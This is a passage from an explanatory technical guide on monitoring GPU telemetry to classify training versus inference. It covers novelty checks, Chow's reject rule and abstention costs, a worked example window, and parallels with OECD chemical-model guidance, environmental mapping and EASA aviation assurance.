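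It helps if the plot shows the most similar recordings from each class and a few random ones on the same axes. The most similar recordings show what the window might be, and the random ones show how much ordinary work varies. Ideally, the investigator should examine the plot before seeing the score, because someone who already knows that the classifier answered "training" may well see a training rhythm in an irregular trace.

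Job records can reveal novelty that isn't visible in the telemetry. If the records show that a video-generation program was running, and no training example came from such a program, the window is unfamiliar even if all its features look ordinary. Records also help explain alarms. Bidollahkhani and colleagues point out that many public GPU datasets lack scheduler records, which makes it hard to tell a developing fault from a change of workload.

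However, a record is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. A verifier who measures a GPU because they don't trust the operator's declaration can use that declaration to find possible reasons why a window looks strange, but not to confirm its label.

### High scores need the same checks

Checking only the windows with low scores would miss confident errors, although it would save time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 windows come from an unrecorded kind of work, and the classifier is at least 90% confident about 60 of them. If half of those 60 labels are wrong, 30 errors reach the user unchecked.

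Chemical safety has a similar problem. (Q)SAR models predict properties of a chemical, such as toxicity, from its structure. The OECD's guidance, *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), discusses models that search a molecule for fragments linked to a harmful effect. If such a model finds none, the molecule may be harmless, or it may contain a harmful fragment that the model never learned. A telemetry classifier could likewise be confident that a job isn't training because the window shows none of the signs of training in the examples it learned from.

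Software can run the first and third checks on every window because they need little computation. People then only have to examine plots and job records for windows that fail a check or get a low score. They should also examine a small random sample of the confident windows that passed, since the checks can fail silently.

The results fall into four cases:

| Novelty check | Confidence | Likely meaning | Action |
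|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | High | The window resembles recorded work, and the classes are easy to separate there | Use the label, and quote the error rate from held-out runs |
| Familiar | Low | The classes overlap | Withhold the label, and try another feature, a longer recording or a different test |
| Unfamiliar | High | The classifier is extrapolating, and may be right or wrong | Withhold the label, and send the case to a person |
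| Unfamiliar | Low | The features conflict, or the model returns a middling score far from its data | Withhold the label, find the unfamiliar feature and record similar work |

Unfamiliar windows with high confidence deserve priority over those with low confidence, since nothing in the score would make a user hesitate.

Windows don't always fit one of these cases. The OECD guidance recognises an intermediate group of chemicals near the edge of a model's range, for which predictions may be usable for some purposes after a closer look. For telemetry, the closer look can start with the rest of the run. A single borderline window among a hundred ordinary ones is probably due to chance, but if most windows in a run are borderline, the run is more likely to be something new.

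### When to withhold a familiar label

For windows that pass the novelty check, a simple calculation sets the score below which the monitor withholds the label. Chow (1970) described the optimal rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that this rule compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from abstaining.

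Suppose that a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the most probable class has probability p, giving that label costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper if 1 − p > c, so the monitor should abstain when

p < 1 − c

If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, c is 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.9. With two classes, p is never below 0.5, so a monitor should always answer if c is 0.5 or more.

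The two kinds of error may have different costs. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for undeclared training would accept more false alarms to avoid missing any, while a cloud provider would rather not flag its customers' legitimate work. If a false alarm costs a and a missed training run costs b, the same reasoning gives two cut-offs:

- label the window "training" if P(training) ≥ 1 − c/a
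- label it "not training" if P(training) ≤ c/b

For a regulator with a = 1, b = 5 and c = 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.9 and 0.02, and every window in between goes to a person. For a provider with a = 5 and b = 1, the cut-offs are 0.98 and 0.1.

All of this assumes that p is a valid probability. If the classifier gives unfamiliar windows a confidence of 0.95 but is right about only 60% of them, Chow's rule with c = 0.1 accepts each label at an expected loss of 0.4, when abstaining would have meant a loss of 0.1. The novelty check therefore has to come first, because it determines whether p can be trusted.

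Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate without labels, using the rejection rates at different cut-offs. This is possible because windows just above a cut-off of 0.9 should be wrong about 10% of the time, so raising the cut-off to reject 100 more of them should remove about ten errors. The calculation is convenient for a monitor, but it can be badly misleading. If 1,000 accepted windows all have a confidence of 0.97, the predicted number of errors is 30. If 100 of those windows are unfamiliar and the classifier gets only 60 of them right, the true number is about 67.

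The probabilities can be wrong for familiar work too. The GPU classifier weights its examples as if training made up half of all work. If a P(training) of 0.9 is accurate for that even mixture, the correct probability is 0.32 at a site where only 5% of windows are training. With c = 0.1, the rule should abstain there instead of labelling the window "training".

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate cut-off for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. This could help with a classifier that is consistently overconfident about one class. They probably can't replace a novelty check, because choosing the cut-offs requires labelled examples, which don't exist for unrecorded work.

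### The cost of abstaining too often

A monitor that withheld nearly all labels would avoid nearly all errors, but it would be useless. If 1,000 GPUs each produced a new window every 15 seconds, and a person spent two minutes on each withheld label, withholding 5% of the labels would create 400 hours of work for every hour of operation.

Treating each run as one case makes the work manageable. If each GPU runs one job at a time and the average job lasts two hours, about 500 jobs start every hour. If 5% of them need attention, one person has 25 cases to review each hour, which takes 50 minutes.

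The value of c also depends on how busy the staff are. When a queue builds up, each new case waits longer and gets less attention, so abstaining does more harm and c rises. If c rises from 0.1 to 0.3, Chow's cut-off falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Lowering the cut-off this way is reasonable only for familiar windows, because unfamiliar ones have no valid probability to compare with it.

Having a good alternative ready also makes abstention less disruptive. Gohil and colleagues propose using a detailed simulator for Google's server designs whenever the model is uncertain. The simulator takes hours, but server designers can wait. For systems that need an answer within milliseconds, they suggest running a simple rule alongside the model so that a safe decision is always available. Telemetry monitoring usually leaves time to record for longer, read another sensor or ask the job's owner.

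A high abstention rate can also make a classifier look better than it is. The OECD guidance notes that narrowing a model's range generally improves its measured performance. A monitor with 99.9% accuracy may have answered for only 40% of the windows, so a report should give both figures.

Abstaining can also distort statistics about the site. Suppose 200 of 1,000 windows are training and 800 are inference. If the monitor withholds 4 training labels and 240 inference labels and gets the rest right, training makes up 196 of the 756 labelled windows, or 26%, although the true share is 20%. Anyone who uses the labels to estimate how much training a site does has to account for the withheld windows.

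### One window from start to finish

Suppose a site uses a forest to separate training from inference, and the forest gives a 30-second window a P(training) of 0.545.

The window contains all 270 readings, one second apart and within their physical limits. Its mean power is 300 watts, or 9.0 kilojoules over 30 seconds, and the GPU's separate energy counter rose by 9.1 kilojoules. The close match makes lost readings or a wrong unit very unlikely.

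The plot shows three bursts of about four seconds at 600 watts, separated by stops of about six seconds at 100 watts. Utilisation falls to zero during the stops, while memory use stays constant. The most similar recordings from both classes have much shorter stops.

In this window, the mean power is well within the training range, but the idle fraction is 0.60, above the upper limit of 0.31 in the reference data. The check on combinations, which uses the distance to the nearest recording, gives a novelty p-value of 0.003. The site weights its 399 threshold runs equally. In one run, 20% of the windows scored at least as high as the new window, and in the other 398 none did, so the p-value is (1 + 0.2)/400.

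A p-value of 0.003 isn't conclusive when a monitor checks 240 windows an hour on each GPU, because an ordinary GPU could produce a value this low about 0.7 times an hour. The investigator therefore looks at the rest of the run and finds p-values below 0.01 in 36 of its 40 non-overlapping windows. These windows aren't independent, but a single odd half-minute couldn't have produced all 36 low values.

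According to the job records, the program summarises documents in batches of 512. The inference runs in the training data used batches of 1 to 64. In the storage system's log, each new batch takes about six seconds to arrive, which matches the length of the stops.

The investigator looks at the score only at this point. Chow's rule with c = 0.1 would also have withheld the label, because 0.545 is below 0.9. But it would have treated the window as class overlap, and the site might then have spent weeks looking for a better feature. If the score had been 0.95, the rule would have accepted the label "training", which is wrong if the job records are correct.

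The records suggest two possible causes, slow storage and large batches. To separate them, the site can run the same job with the documents already loaded into memory. If the idle gaps disappear and the novelty score returns to normal, the gaps were responsible. If the novelty score stays high, the batch size probably matters too.

The site can report that the telemetry is complete, that the idle fraction is 0.60 against a recorded limit of 0.31, that the novelty p-value is 0.003, and that it is withholding the classifier's label. It can add that the job records describe inference with slow storage, as long as it names the records as the source. It should not report a 54.5% chance of training, because nobody has tested the classifier on windows like this. It also should not call the job suspicious, because slow storage is a common and innocent problem.

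### Recording new runs and widening the range

If such jobs are common at the site, withholding every label soon becomes impractical, and the site should record more of these jobs. The new recordings have to include both training and inference jobs. If every new run with long idle gaps is inference, the forest can learn that an idle fraction above 0.31 means inference. It would then mislabel a training job that waits for its data, and do so with high confidence.

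A reasonable plan would use four batch sizes (64, 128, 256 and 512), three idle fractions (0, 0.3 and 0.6) and both classes, for 24 combinations. With six five-minute runs per combination, the 144 runs would take 12 hours on one GPU. The labels should come from programs that the site runs itself, because using the classifier's own labels would train it to repeat its errors.

Rahman and Tajdari expanded their collection in a similar way. In the last round, they added ordinary recordings of language model inference on data-centre GPUs, using models of matching size.

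The site then has to divide the recordings by run, so that it doesn't test the forest on windows from runs used to fit it. For each combination, the site could use two runs to refit the classifier and the novelty check, one to set the alarm level and three for testing. That leaves 72 test runs. If the classifier labels all of them correctly and the runs are independent, the site can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar runs is below about 4.1%. Spreading the recordings over several days and GPUs makes independence more plausible.

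The test works only if the site uses those 72 runs once. The OECD guidance warns that using test data to choose or adjust a model very probably makes it look more accurate than it is. If the site changes a feature because the first test went badly, it needs new runs for the next test.

Even a proper split can't reveal an error that affects all the recordings. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) describes commercial systems that automatically retrain their models on new data every few hours or days. If the new data are corrupted, the held-out part is probably corrupted in the same way, so the retrained model passes its test and then performs badly in use. New telemetry runs therefore need the same checks for missing readings and wrong units as the window that prompted them.

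The site should also repeat its older tests, because adding runs can reduce accuracy on work the classifier used to label correctly, and a broader reference collection makes the novelty check less sensitive.

After these tests, the site can declare a wider range, but only for the conditions tested. The runs in this plan support labels for idle fractions up to about 0.6 at the tested batch sizes. They provide no evidence about a job that is idle 90% of the time.

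### How other fields handle unfamiliar inputs

Several other fields check inputs before using a model's predictions. In commercial machine learning, these checks mainly look for broken data. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that input errors can cancel any improvement in the model, and that the data deserve as much care as the algorithm. The first check in the telemetry procedure has the same purpose.

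The OECD guidance most closely resembles the whole procedure. An assessor first checks that the input is correct, then that the chemical falls within the model's range, then that the prediction is reliable, and finally that it is suitable for its purpose. If the chemical is clearly outside the range, the assessor should normally ignore the prediction, but may use it with a valid justification, such as when a laboratory test is technically impossible and the assessor still needs a number. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* adds a standard format for reporting results that combine several predictions.

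The OECD guidance requires a new assessment when someone uses the same model for a different regulatory purpose. A similar requirement would be useful for telemetry, because a label with a 5% error rate may be good enough for planning electricity supply but not for accusing a company of breaking a rule.

In environmental mapping, Meyer and Pebesma define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error holds on average. To choose a limit on dissimilarity from the training data, they created 972 artificial mapping tasks, each with 25 to 100 sample points, so they could compare every prediction with the true value. With the limit at the 95th percentile of the training data's own dissimilarity, errors inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, while errors outside it were considerably larger.

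This is a stronger test than most novelty checks get, because it measures whether the limit separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones. A telemetry site could do the same by comparing error rates above and below its alarm level in runs of known work. But the result is an average over artificial tasks with continuous values, and doesn't guarantee that any given prediction inside the area is accurate. The 95th percentile may also not suit telemetry.

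Map makers sometimes use expert judgement instead of a calculation. According to Meyer and Pebesma, many global maps leave out Antarctica because it clearly differs from the places with data. They also cite a world map of soil worms that includes predictions for central Africa, where the researchers had no samples. Meyer and Pebesma recommend publishing the area of applicability with every map, so that readers can see which predictions have support.

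Aviation regulators start from the intended use instead of the training data. In a paper for an ICAO (United Nations aviation agency) meeting, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within its "declared operational domain", the conditions in which its developers intend it to operate. The required evidence includes robustness tests and continued performance monitoring. *CoDANN II*, an earlier report on neural networks by EASA and Daedalean, covers out-of-distribution inputs in its safety assessment. It also covers runtime monitoring in its example of detecting other aircraft.

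EASA is preparing more detailed rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA opened a three-month consultation in November 2025 on the first part of a two-stage proposal. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act.

A data centre could declare its domain in the same way, by listing the GPU models, driver versions, programs, batch sizes and idle fractions for which it has tested the classifier. The hard part is turning that list into limits on the classifier's inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to turn a system's operating conditions into requirements for its neural network. Some conditions can't be turned into limits on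 telemetry readings at all. To check batch size, for example, the data centre would have to compare its job records with the declared range.
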